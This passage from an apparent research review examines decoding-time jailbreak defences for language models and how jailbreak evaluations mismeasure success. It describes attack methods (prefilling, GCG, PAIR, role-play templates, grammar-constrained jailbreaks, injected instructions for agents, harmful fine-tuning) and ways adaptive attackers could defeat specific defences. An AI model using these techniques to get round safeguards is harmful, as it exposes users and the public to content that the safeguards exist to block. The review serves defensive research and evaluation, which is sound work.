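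Xu and colleagues limited the defence to two tokens because steering every token would make replies too cautious and require running two models for the whole reply. They also expected two tokens to be enough, because earlier attacks had worked by getting the model to start with an agreeable phrase.

The table shows attack success rates from 2024, on models that are now old. DeepInception is a ready-made role-play template.

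| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness scored out of 10, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63, whereas the expert alone scored 3.46. Each token took 7% longer to generate. The defence was much less effective on Dolphin, the model without refusal training. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and plain harmful requests succeeded 66% of the time, down from 90%.

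Xu and colleagues don't seem to have tested attacks designed to beat the defence. They generated prompts for each model and report no attack optimised against the combined decoder. The formula doesn't hide gradients, so someone with both models could search for a prompt that raises 3e − 2p, much as GCG already raises p. The expert is also not very hard to fool, since PAIR prompts succeeded against it 18% of the time when it ran alone. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing w and the number of protected tokens at random to counter attacks designed for SafeDecoding, but the moving-target experiments described earlier give little reason to expect this to help much.

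### Why the first few tokens matter so much

A defence that controls only the first two of several hundred tokens can work because ordinary safety training also acts mostly on the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that token probabilities differed most at the first few positions of a harmful reply and much less after that.

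The opening words of a reply can make even a model without safety training look safe. One such model, the base version of Llama-2-7B, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that begins with an apology rarely continues with instructions.

An attacker can also write the start of the reply and have the model continue it, which is called a prefilling attack. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues explain this with the extreme case of a model that gives the first token of a harmful answer zero probability and every later token a probability of one. The whole answer would have zero probability, but anyone who supplied the first token would get the rest.

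SafeDecoding therefore strengthens the part of the reply where safety training is already strongest and leaves the rest unchanged. In 31 of 250 replies, the model refused at first and then helped anyway. Xu and colleagues mainly judged replies by searching for refusal phrases, a method that would count such a reply as safe. On another model, Guanaco, DeepInception's success rate under SafeDecoding was 2% by this measure, but GPT-4 rated the same replies 2.54 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. On Vicuna, the average GPT-4 rating for this attack fell from 3.62 to 1.08, so SafeDecoding did make those replies less harmful.

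Qi and colleagues tried to extend the training instead. They wrote 256 examples in which a reply begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switches to a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them together with ordinary requests:

| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
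| Changing the decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Usefulness hardly changed. The last row shows the 2023 attack by Huang, Gupta and colleagues. Deeper training helps against this attack because the model can still avoid a harmful answer after sampling a token that departs from its usual refusal. GCG remained more effective, perhaps because its adversarial string stays in the prompt and can influence every token of the reply.

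Newer training methods also steer models away from harmful text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply, the staged method suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and models trained with it resisted prefilling better.

### Steering without a second model

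Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, replace the expert with a fixed list of adjustments. They took 26 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and averaged the token probabilities at the start of each kind of reply. The adjustment D(x) is a token's average probability in refusals minus its average in harmful answers, so it is positive for "sorry" and negative for "sure". For the first three tokens of a reply, the decoder ranks candidates by

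p(x) + s · D(x)

The strength s depends on an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, which measures how much the model's answers differ across several variations of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that harmful prompts tend to have low uncertainty. When the score is 0.6 or lower, s is at least 4, and above 0.6 it is zero, which turns the defence off.

That jump makes LightDefense work more like a detector with a switch than like gradual steering. Two tokens' probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with s at 4 or more, a refusal token outranks any token whose D is lower by more than 0.25, even one the model had given a probability of 1. Once the defence is on, the model's original probabilities hardly matter, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the uncertainty score. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts whose variations get very different answers, because these would turn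 the defence off.

Yang and colleagues don't describe such an attack. They call GCG adaptive, but only in the sense that it adapts to a model. Their success rates for undefended models are also identical to those in *SafeDecoding*, which suggests they reused its published attack prompts, written before LightDefense existed. On Vicuna, those prompts succeeded 0% to 2% of the time.

They did measure wrongly refused requests, using 250 harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process:

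| Defence | Refused by Vicuna | Refused by Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| SafeDecoding | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| LightDefense | 3.8% | 2.5% |

When the steering strength was fixed instead of varying with uncertainty, Vicuna refused 37.8% of the harmless questions. Steering alone therefore causes far too many needless refusals, and the detector keeps the defence usable. The reported slowdown is only 1% per token, but that figure may leave out the time needed to answer the variations of the prompt.

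### Watching the whole reply

A jailbreak can disguise a harmful request more easily than the answer to it, because a useful answer has to contain the harmful details. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes each token, as it writes.

The monitor uses two clusters of hidden states, one fitted to 8,000 harmless instructions and the other to 10,000 harmful ones. During generation, it scores whether the model's hidden states are closer to the harmless or the harmful cluster, averaged over eight layers and the last eight tokens. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the model itself classifies the text so far as safe or unsafe. If the text is unsafe, the reply ends. Otherwise, the score resets and generation continues.

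Across 12 existing attacks, TrajGuard cut the average success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama 2, from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1, and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna. It did worst on Mistral-7B, where 10% of attacks still succeeded. Prompts written in a cipher were among the hardest to stop, with success rates of 10% to 19% across the four models.

The second check is needed to limit false alarms on harmless requests, which rose by 18.4 percentage points without it. With it, they rose by 1.5 points on XSTest and not at all on ordinary instructions. But Liu and colleagues measured a 37% false-alarm rate on XSTest for Vicuna with no defence, while Yang and colleagues measured 2.2%. The two teams must have counted refusals very differently, so we can't use their figures to judge which defence causes fewer false alarms.

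TrajGuard also stopped attacks only after the model had written part of its reply, usually 18 to 33 tokens but about 86 for DeepInception. A service that shows text as the model writes it would already have displayed those tokens. The experiments also limited replies to a fixed length (the paper gives 128 tokens as an example), so they provide little evidence of how well TrajGuard handles an attack that delays the harmful part for several paragraphs.

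Liu and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that an attacker with full access could optimise a prompt to keep the hidden states near the harmless cluster, and they leave this as an open problem. A similar attack, which imitated harmless inputs, defeated the image defence The Odds are Odd. An attack on TrajGuard would also have to get past its second check, but only if the first check raised an alarm.

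*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a clearer signal for this kind of monitoring. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through a reply makes it much easier to use the model's hidden states to tell harmful text from harmless text. The signal gets stronger as the reply gets longer, after guards on the first few tokens have stopped working.

### Choosing the safest of several replies

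A provider can also generate several replies and return the one that a safety scorer rates highest. This is often called best-of-N sampling, although here the defender makes the N attempts. The method works only with random sampling.

With a perfect scorer, a harmful reply gets through only if all the candidates are harmful. If each has a 20% chance of being harmful, four candidates reduce the risk to 0.16%. If a strong jailbreak raises that chance to 95%, four candidates still leave a risk of 81%.

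Real scorers make mistakes, and more candidates give them more opportunities to do so. Suppose that 20% of replies are harmful and that one harmful reply in 20 fools the scorer into giving it the top rating. The chance of returning a harmful reply is then 1 − 0.99^n + 0.19^n for n candidates:

| Candidates | Harmful reply returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |

Letting a scorer choose from a few candidate responses helps a lot, but letting it choose from a hundred is worse than generating only one, because each extra candidate is another chance for a harmful response to fool the scorer. The method can also make the model refuse more harmless requests. If the model wrongly refuses a question 5% of the time and the scorer always ranks a refusal highest, choosing from four candidates raises the refusal rate to about 19%. The scorer therefore has to reward useful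 answers as well as safe ones.

There is little experimental evidence for or against this arithmetic. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) called the effect of such parallel methods on robustness largely unexplored, and did not test them.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the length of this reasoning is another generation setting. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied this length on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Their experiments included attackers who adapted to the target model, unlike most work on steering decoders.

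One attacker was a language model that received descriptions of its failures and could try up to 25 times. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted instructions, more reasoning generally reduced the attack success rate towards zero. On requests for harmful information, more reasoning made little difference, and the attacker needed only a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

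Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the obvious bad intent from a request, so the new version might not have broken the model's rules, even though the judge counted the answer as harmful. This is a reasonable objection to the measurement, but an attacker can still get useful information by asking an innocent-sounding question.

In another test, 40 people tried to break o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 working prompts at each of five levels, and the researchers then tried prompts from each level on the others:

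| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts people needed, equivalent to cutting p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from about 9% to 4%. The averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes, and the middle three levels are indistinguishable. People still found all the prompts they needed at every level, so for this kind of request, more reasoning seems to delay success more than prevent it.

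Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, forcing them to reason for anywhere from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection, with QwQ-32B going from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. It again brought no clear gain on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length. They used only simple attacks, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

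Their main objection is that a model may work through harmful details before refusing, and the refusal doesn't help if the user can read the reasoning. When they judged only the reasoning, longer reasoning reduced robustness on harmful requests by 20% to 40%. Each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear, much as each extra attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed. Hiding the reasoning helps but isn't completely reliable. In a public contest, people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

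Attackers can also influence how long a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and so made it easier to break, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones, at every level but the lowest. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that exploits long reasoning by giving the model long, harmless puzzles, and reports that the internal signal associated with refusal weakens as the reasoning grows.

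*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, which may explain the mixed results. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule it has learned, but it can't help if the model doesn't know the rule or the rule doesn't clearly cover the request.

### When the attacker controls the decoder

Anyone running an open-weight model can switch these defences off, just as they can change ordinary decoding settings. They can leave out the expert, the monitor or the scorer, cut the reasoning short, or use a safety scorer in reverse to pick the most harmful reply.

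Hosted services can also let users control part of the decoding. If users may write the start of a reply, they can fill the positions that SafeDecoding and LightDefense protect. If they may choose the reasoning effort, they can pick the level at which the model is most vulnerable. Some services also let users supply a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next, so that the output is always valid code or data. An ordinary refusal isn't valid code, so the grammar can rule it out. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) describes CodeSpear, an attack that uses such a grammar, and CodeShield, a defence that trains the model to write harmless decoy code instead.

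CodeShield did face an adaptive attacker, a language model that could tighten the grammar up to 10 times to exclude the decoys it had seen. Attack success on three models hardly rose and sometimes fell. However, the test probably understates the risk, because it counted only the reply from the final round, while a real attacker would keep the best reply from any round.

Deeper safety training and CodeShield both change the model's weights, so they still work when someone else chooses the decoding settings. But an attacker who has the weights can also change them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. Their more deeply trained version was still vulnerable to fine-tuning, although less so in several cases.

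## How can a measurement make a setting look safer or weaker than it is?

Most of the success rates in earlier sections depend on an automated judge, and the choice of judge can change the result more than the decoding settings do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes an experiment in which Llama 2 7B answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each at T = 0.8, with no jailbreak added. With one reply per request, three automatic procedures had all put the success rate at 0%. With 100 replies, they disagreed widely:

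| How a request counts as broken | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| At least one reply contains no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| A trained classifier flags the riskiest-looking reply | 80% |
| A model judge rates at least one reply as specific and convincing | 50% |
| One researcher's informal reading | about 42% |

Asking again clearly mattered, since even the informal reading found about 21 broken requests. But using the phrase list gave more than twice that number, and some of the replies counted as breaks were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

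No judge was the strictest on every attack. Across three models, the phrase list counted 96.0% of attacks that translate the request into a language such as Zulu as successes, the classifier 62.7% and the model judge 2.7%. In 31 of 50 cases on Vicuna, the reply selected for the classifier only translated the request back into English. With DeepInception, the role-play template, the classifier counted no attacks as successes, while the model judge counted 37.3%.

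### More replies mean more chances for a mistake

A judge's false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags as harmful. If a model gives k harmless replies to a request and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the request counts as broken is 1 − (1 − f)^k:

| False-positive rate | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
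| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | about 100% |

If a judge correctly labels 99.5% of harmless replies, a model that gives only harmless replies would have a measured ASR@100 of 39%. The figure rises more slowly as samples are added if the judge's mistakes cluster on certain requests.

This error also inflates the score more under sampling than under greedy decoding. When a prompt is tried 100 times, greedy decoding produces nearly the same reply each time, so a consistent judge has effectively one chance to mark a safe reply as harmful. Sampling produces different replies, which give the judge 100 chances. For a perfectly safe model, greedy decoding would score about 0.5% and sampling 39%.

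False positives can also hide a real improvement. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for a single reply:

reported rate = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

Suppose that a new setting halves the true chance of a harmful reply from 0.1% to 0.05%, and that the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but also flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The true ASR@100 falls from 9.5% to 4.9%, but the reported one falls only from 45% to 42%, because most of the flagged replies are harmless.

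The formula also shows how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. But the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first and wrongly flags more harmless replies from the second. The same could happen with two decoding settings if one produces longer or stranger replies.

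### How often judges are wrong

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models under several attacks. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped. Four other judges then labelled a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

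They might do better across everything a model writes, because the selection left out replies that the first judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to label. But accuracy matters most on the flagged replies, because the attack success rate depends on them.

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards. They multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. This lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged replies, because the attack succeeds if even one of them is harmful. It also leaves out harmful replies that the first judge missed. Hughes and colleagues checked their apparent successes by hand, so the Best-of-N results described earlier should be less inflated.

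Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful, ten of them give a 92% chance that at least one is. That calculation doesn't hold for a request that the model always refuses. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 2,000 harmless replies would produce ten flags, so somebody still has to read the flagged replies. Adding more judges can't replace that reading, because on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

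In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The gap between the attack success rates measured with each judge varied by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models. They suggest that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence should check about 100 replies by hand.

Checking 100 replies can reveal a very inaccurate judge, but it matters which replies are checked. If someone checks 100 random harmless replies and finds that the judge flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be about 3%. At 100 attempts per request, a 3% rate would make the attack appear to succeed on 95% of requests where every reply was harmless. When each request has many attempts, checking the replies the judge flagged is a better use of the time.

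### Random verdicts

A language model used as a judge may sample its verdicts, so it has a temperature too. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, for ten verdicts on each attack. Counting an attack as successful only when all ten verdicts were "harmful" lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. The success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at a temperature of 0, both rules gave the same result, so the difference came entirely from the judge's randomness.

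Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 had a larger effect. Under the ten-verdict rule, it cut the measured success rate of Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction wrongly describes this 54-point drop as an inflation of the single-verdict rate.

The measured success rate can be expected to fall if a reply counts as harmful only when the judge flags it ten times in a row at a temperature of 1. Suppose the judge assigns a 90% probability to the verdict "harmful" for a given reply. At a temperature of 0 it flags the reply every time, but at a temperature of 1 it flags the reply ten times in a row only 35% of the time. If every successful reply were like this, a success rate of 86% would fall to 30%. If the judge gives only one verdict per reply, randomness can move the rate either way, because the judge also occasionally flags replies that it rates as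 probably harmless.

The ten-verdict rule removes some false positives, but it also excludes many replies that probably are harmful, including any with nine "harmful" verdicts out of ten. A majority vote would exclude fewer of these. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

These experiments may have used only 10 requests. The rates of 96%, 80%, 86% and 32% are all multiples of 2%, which fits 10 requests attacked five times each. If so, a change of 54 points is 27 outcomes out of 50. That is too large to be luck, but it could come from as few as six requests.

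A judge whose labels vary randomly can also make a deterministic setting look unstable. Larsen examined requests for which a model had produced identical text in all five greedy runs. The judge, running at its default temperature of 1, gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 of these requests for Qwen 2.5, compared with 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1. Measuring the judge's noise on Llama alone would have badly underestimated it for Qwen.

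### Success once or success every time

ASR@k is the right measure for an attacker who needs only one harmful reply. Someone who wants to publish a jailbreak, or who needs it to work at every step of a longer task, cares whether it succeeds every time. The chance that it succeeds on all k tries is p^k.

The two measures can rank the same settings in opposite orders. Take the invented set of 100 prompts from the section on temperature, of which 10 usually work at T = 1 and 90 rarely do:

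| What counts as success | Greedy decoding | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, and it is harmful | 10% | 9.9% |
| At least one of five replies is harmful | 10% | 22% |
| All five replies are harmful | 10% | 2.1% |

In these figures, sampling at T = 1 makes no difference, doubles the risk or cuts it by four fifths, depending on which question is being asked. The second row is the relevant one for a provider worried about persistent attackers.

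Monteuuis and colleagues describe published success rates as inflated because many prompts fail on a second try. They are using the standard in the third row, and their criticism is fair if a paper claims that its prompts work reliably. But it doesn't show that the model was any safer, since an attacker can ignore the failed attempts.

Measuring stability by majority label causes a similar problem. Larsen found that the label of a single reply from Llama 3.1 matched the most common label among five replies for 98.7% of requests under greedy decoding, but only 90.3% at T = 1. This is a sensible test of whether one reply represents the model's usual behaviour, but it counts a model that complies twice and refuses three times as refusing, even though an attacker would have what they wanted.

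Real models show the same reversal between one attempt and many. In their experiments on sampling-aware attacks, Beyer and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B unaltered harmful requests. With one reply per request, greedy decoding had the highest attack success rate, at 16%, compared with 12% at both T = 0.7 and T = 1. With 1,000 replies per request, the rate was 61% at T = 0.7 and 71% at T = 1. Greedy decoding mostly returns the same reply when a request is repeated, so its rate should have stayed near 16%. It looked weakest in the one-reply test but was probably the strongest setting against someone who resends the same words.

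Unequal numbers of attempts also affected a well-known result about decoding settings. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack, which changes only those settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the decoding attack sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, while GCG got one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%, so we can't tell from this comparison which attack is stronger.

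They then repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which becomes large over 49 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a clearer rise even with single replies.

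Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a high-variety decoding setting raises attack success only when combined with many attempts. This condition gives providers little protection, because attackers can normally make many attempts.

### Gibberish is not safety

At high temperatures, one badly chosen token can ruin the rest of a reply. If each token has a 1% chance of doing this, a 20-token refusal will stay intact 82% of the time, but a 200-token set of instructions only 13% of the time. A careful judge won't count the ruined instructions as harmful, so the attack success rate falls, even though the setting ruins long answers to harmless questions just as often.

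A lower success rate can even hide a greater willingness to comply. Here are two invented settings:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable replies | 100% | 20% |
| Harmful share of readable replies | 10% | 30% |
| Measured success with one reply | 10% | 6% |
| Measured success with 100 replies | about 100% | 99.8% |

T = 2 looks safer when a test samples only one reply per prompt, although its readable replies are three times as likely to be harmful. The loss of quality also affects ordinary users more than attackers, because ordinary users get a useless answer four times out of five, while an attacker can generate several replies and keep the one that makes sense.

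Experiments show signs of this. Beyer and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B as far as 2.0 and found that replies quickly became incoherent. This is consistent with the earlier suspicion that incoherent replies explain why Larsen measured the least compliance at T = 1. Researchers could check this by asking the model harmless questions of similar length at the same temperature. If its useful answers decline as fast as its harmful ones, the setting has damaged the model without making it more robust.

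When the judge is careless, gibberish makes a setting look weaker rather than safer. A judge that only checks for a list of refusal phrases counts any nonsense as a successful attack, as happened with Llama 2 at T = 0.8. Huang and colleagues had to filter out replies that contained only markers for unknown text or the end of the text, because their classifier flagged them.

That possibility casts some doubt on another result from Chouldechova and colleagues. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B at T = 2 and drew 50 replies to each. The classifier from the 2023 work flagged at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that a different study had reported for its best jailbreak on the same model. At T = 2, some of the flagged replies may have been nonsense. The two studies also used different judges.

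Many of the 160 requests weren't harmful either. They included questions about how to use adult dating apps, and only one of the 10 requests in the political activity category would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if the model had answered it. Borderline requests like these can exaggerate the effect of temperature, because a model's answers to them change most easily.

### Greedy tests and short lists of requests

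*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* describes greedy decoding as the dominant way to test models against attacks. Testing this way can be misleading when the deployed model samples its replies.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also criticises comparisons between attacks that test one finished prompt and attacks that keep trying until something works. Repeated tries give an attack more chances at both a real success and a false positive. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% when it could try up to 25 replies and DeepInception got one. When both had at most five, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

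Even with a perfect judge and equal numbers of attempts, testing a short list of requests gives an imprecise estimate of an attack's success rate. Collections usually contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often test only 40 to 159 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Comparing two settings is harder still. With 50 separate requests for each setting, a difference between 10 successful attacks and 5 could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the success rate from 20% to 10% requires about 200 requests per setting. Testing the same requests under both settings usually reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between requests then cancel out. Drawing 100 replies to each of 50 requests yields 5,000 replies, which give a good estimate for those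 50 requests but little information about others.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that short lists of requests can be useful, since an attack can need hundreds of thousands of model queries per request, and 50 requests are enough to show a large effect. Most of the effects of decoding settings in earlier sections are not that large, and are no larger than the effects of details that papers often leave out. With a system prompt, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 71% to 85% depending on how the researchers formatted the conversation, filtered the tokens and stored the weights. Without the system prompt, it was 47%.

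## What should an evaluation show before a setting is credited with robustness?

An evaluation also needs an adaptive attack. Careful judging and equal numbers of attempts make a test accurate for the attack the researchers ran, but they can't show how a better attack would have done. A setting may look safe only because nobody has attacked it seriously, as happened with many of the image defences.

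### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Researchers usually test defences by replaying known attack prompts or running a standard attack such as GCG without adapting it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead chose and tuned attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

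Three of the defences change the instructions in the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate classifier to screen text, and two rely on a test meant to stay hidden from the attacker. None of the 12 works through sampling or decoding, so these results don't measure how much protection a temperature or top-p setting gives. They do show that a low attack success rate can be misleading when the attack wasn't adapted to the defence.

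All four attacks followed the same loop: propose prompts, score the results, and use the most promising prompts to write better ones. One attack used gradients to guide the proposals. In two others, a language model wrote the prompts. One of these updated the model's weights through reinforcement learning, and the other was an evolutionary search in which the model revised earlier prompts for up to 800 queries per case. People wrote the prompts in the fourth. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes exploited the scoring instead of beating the defence.

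The table shows results for an AI agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent does simulated office work, and the attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the test.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
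| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never got past MELON or PIGuard, so anyone who tested only that attack would have credited both with complete protection. When the search succeeded, it typically needed only 20 queries against MELON and 46 against PIGuard. PIGuard resisted best, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

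Knowing the defence helps the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON and 95% with one.

GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate with or without a defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the success rate on this model too, but they didn't test that, so Spotlighting may have given it some real protection.

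More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but didn't know which defences might be in place. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours people because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding 75% of the time, and two did worse.

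Most individual submissions failed. With Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, for example, about 0.2% succeeded. At that rate, 1,500 submissions give a 95% chance of at least one success, but a test with one attempt would make the defence look excellent.

### Sampling belongs in the attack

Even an attack that is well adapted to a defence can understate the risk if it samples only one reply to its final prompt. Beyer and colleagues measured how much this matters, treating prompt search and sampling as two uses of one budget. They ran five existing attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, kept every prompt the attacks produced, and sampled many replies to each at T = 0.7. This let them calculate what different splits of the budget would have achieved.

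Sampling took much less computation than searching. One step of GCG takes about as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens, and one step of AutoDAN takes about as much as generating 322. A GCG run of 250 steps therefore takes about as much as generating 23,000 replies, and sampling 200 replies at the end adds less than 1%.

At equal computation, attacks that sampled many replies succeeded up to 37 percentage points more often than the same attacks with one greedy reply. They could also match the single-reply success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation, because they could stop searching much sooner. Sampling only at the end of the search worked about as well as sampling throughout it.

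The number of replies also changed which model looked safer. These are the success rates of GCG after 250 steps, on 100 harmful requests:

| Model | 1 reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply per request and less safe with 50. With only 100 requests, the second gap could be due to chance, but Gemma's apparent advantage has clearly disappeared. The Llama 2 model's result is more worrying for anyone who relies on single replies, because the attack success rate rose thirteenfold.

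Some of the success attributed to attacks' search for better prompts comes from repeated attempts. When Beyer and colleagues sampled the same number of replies to the prompts from every step, only GCG's prompts, and to a lesser extent PAIR's, were consistently more effective than the first one tried. GCG mostly reduced refusals, without making the compliant replies more harmful.

A search objective that makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible often looked worse than the usual objective with one reply, but with 50 replies it did about as well on three of the four models.

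Without any adversarial prompt, success within 1,000 replies on Llama 3.1 8B peaked near T = 1. The model repeated refusals at lower temperatures and produced gibberish at higher ones. An evaluation that compares only greedy decoding with a very high temperature could therefore miss the most dangerous setting. The experiments sampled without truncation, so they don't show how top-p would have changed this trade-off.

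However, more samples can't make up for a weak search. GCG with 50 replies broke only 11% of requests on the model with circuit breakers. Best-of-N broke 52% of requests on such a model in 2024 with up to 10,000 attempts each, and the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. The three teams used different judges and procedures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an evaluator who had run only GCG would have thought the model very robust.

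### Searching for a harmful reply instead of waiting for one

Sampling reveals a harmful reply only if one happens to come up, but someone who can see the model's probabilities can search for one directly. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) defines the jailbreak oracle problem as determining whether, for a given model, prompt, decoder and judge, there is a harmful reply that the decoder would produce with at least a specified probability.

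The probability of any particular reply shrinks with every token, so a fixed cut-off would exclude all long replies. Their cut-off shrinks with length as well:

τ(n) = ε · L(n)

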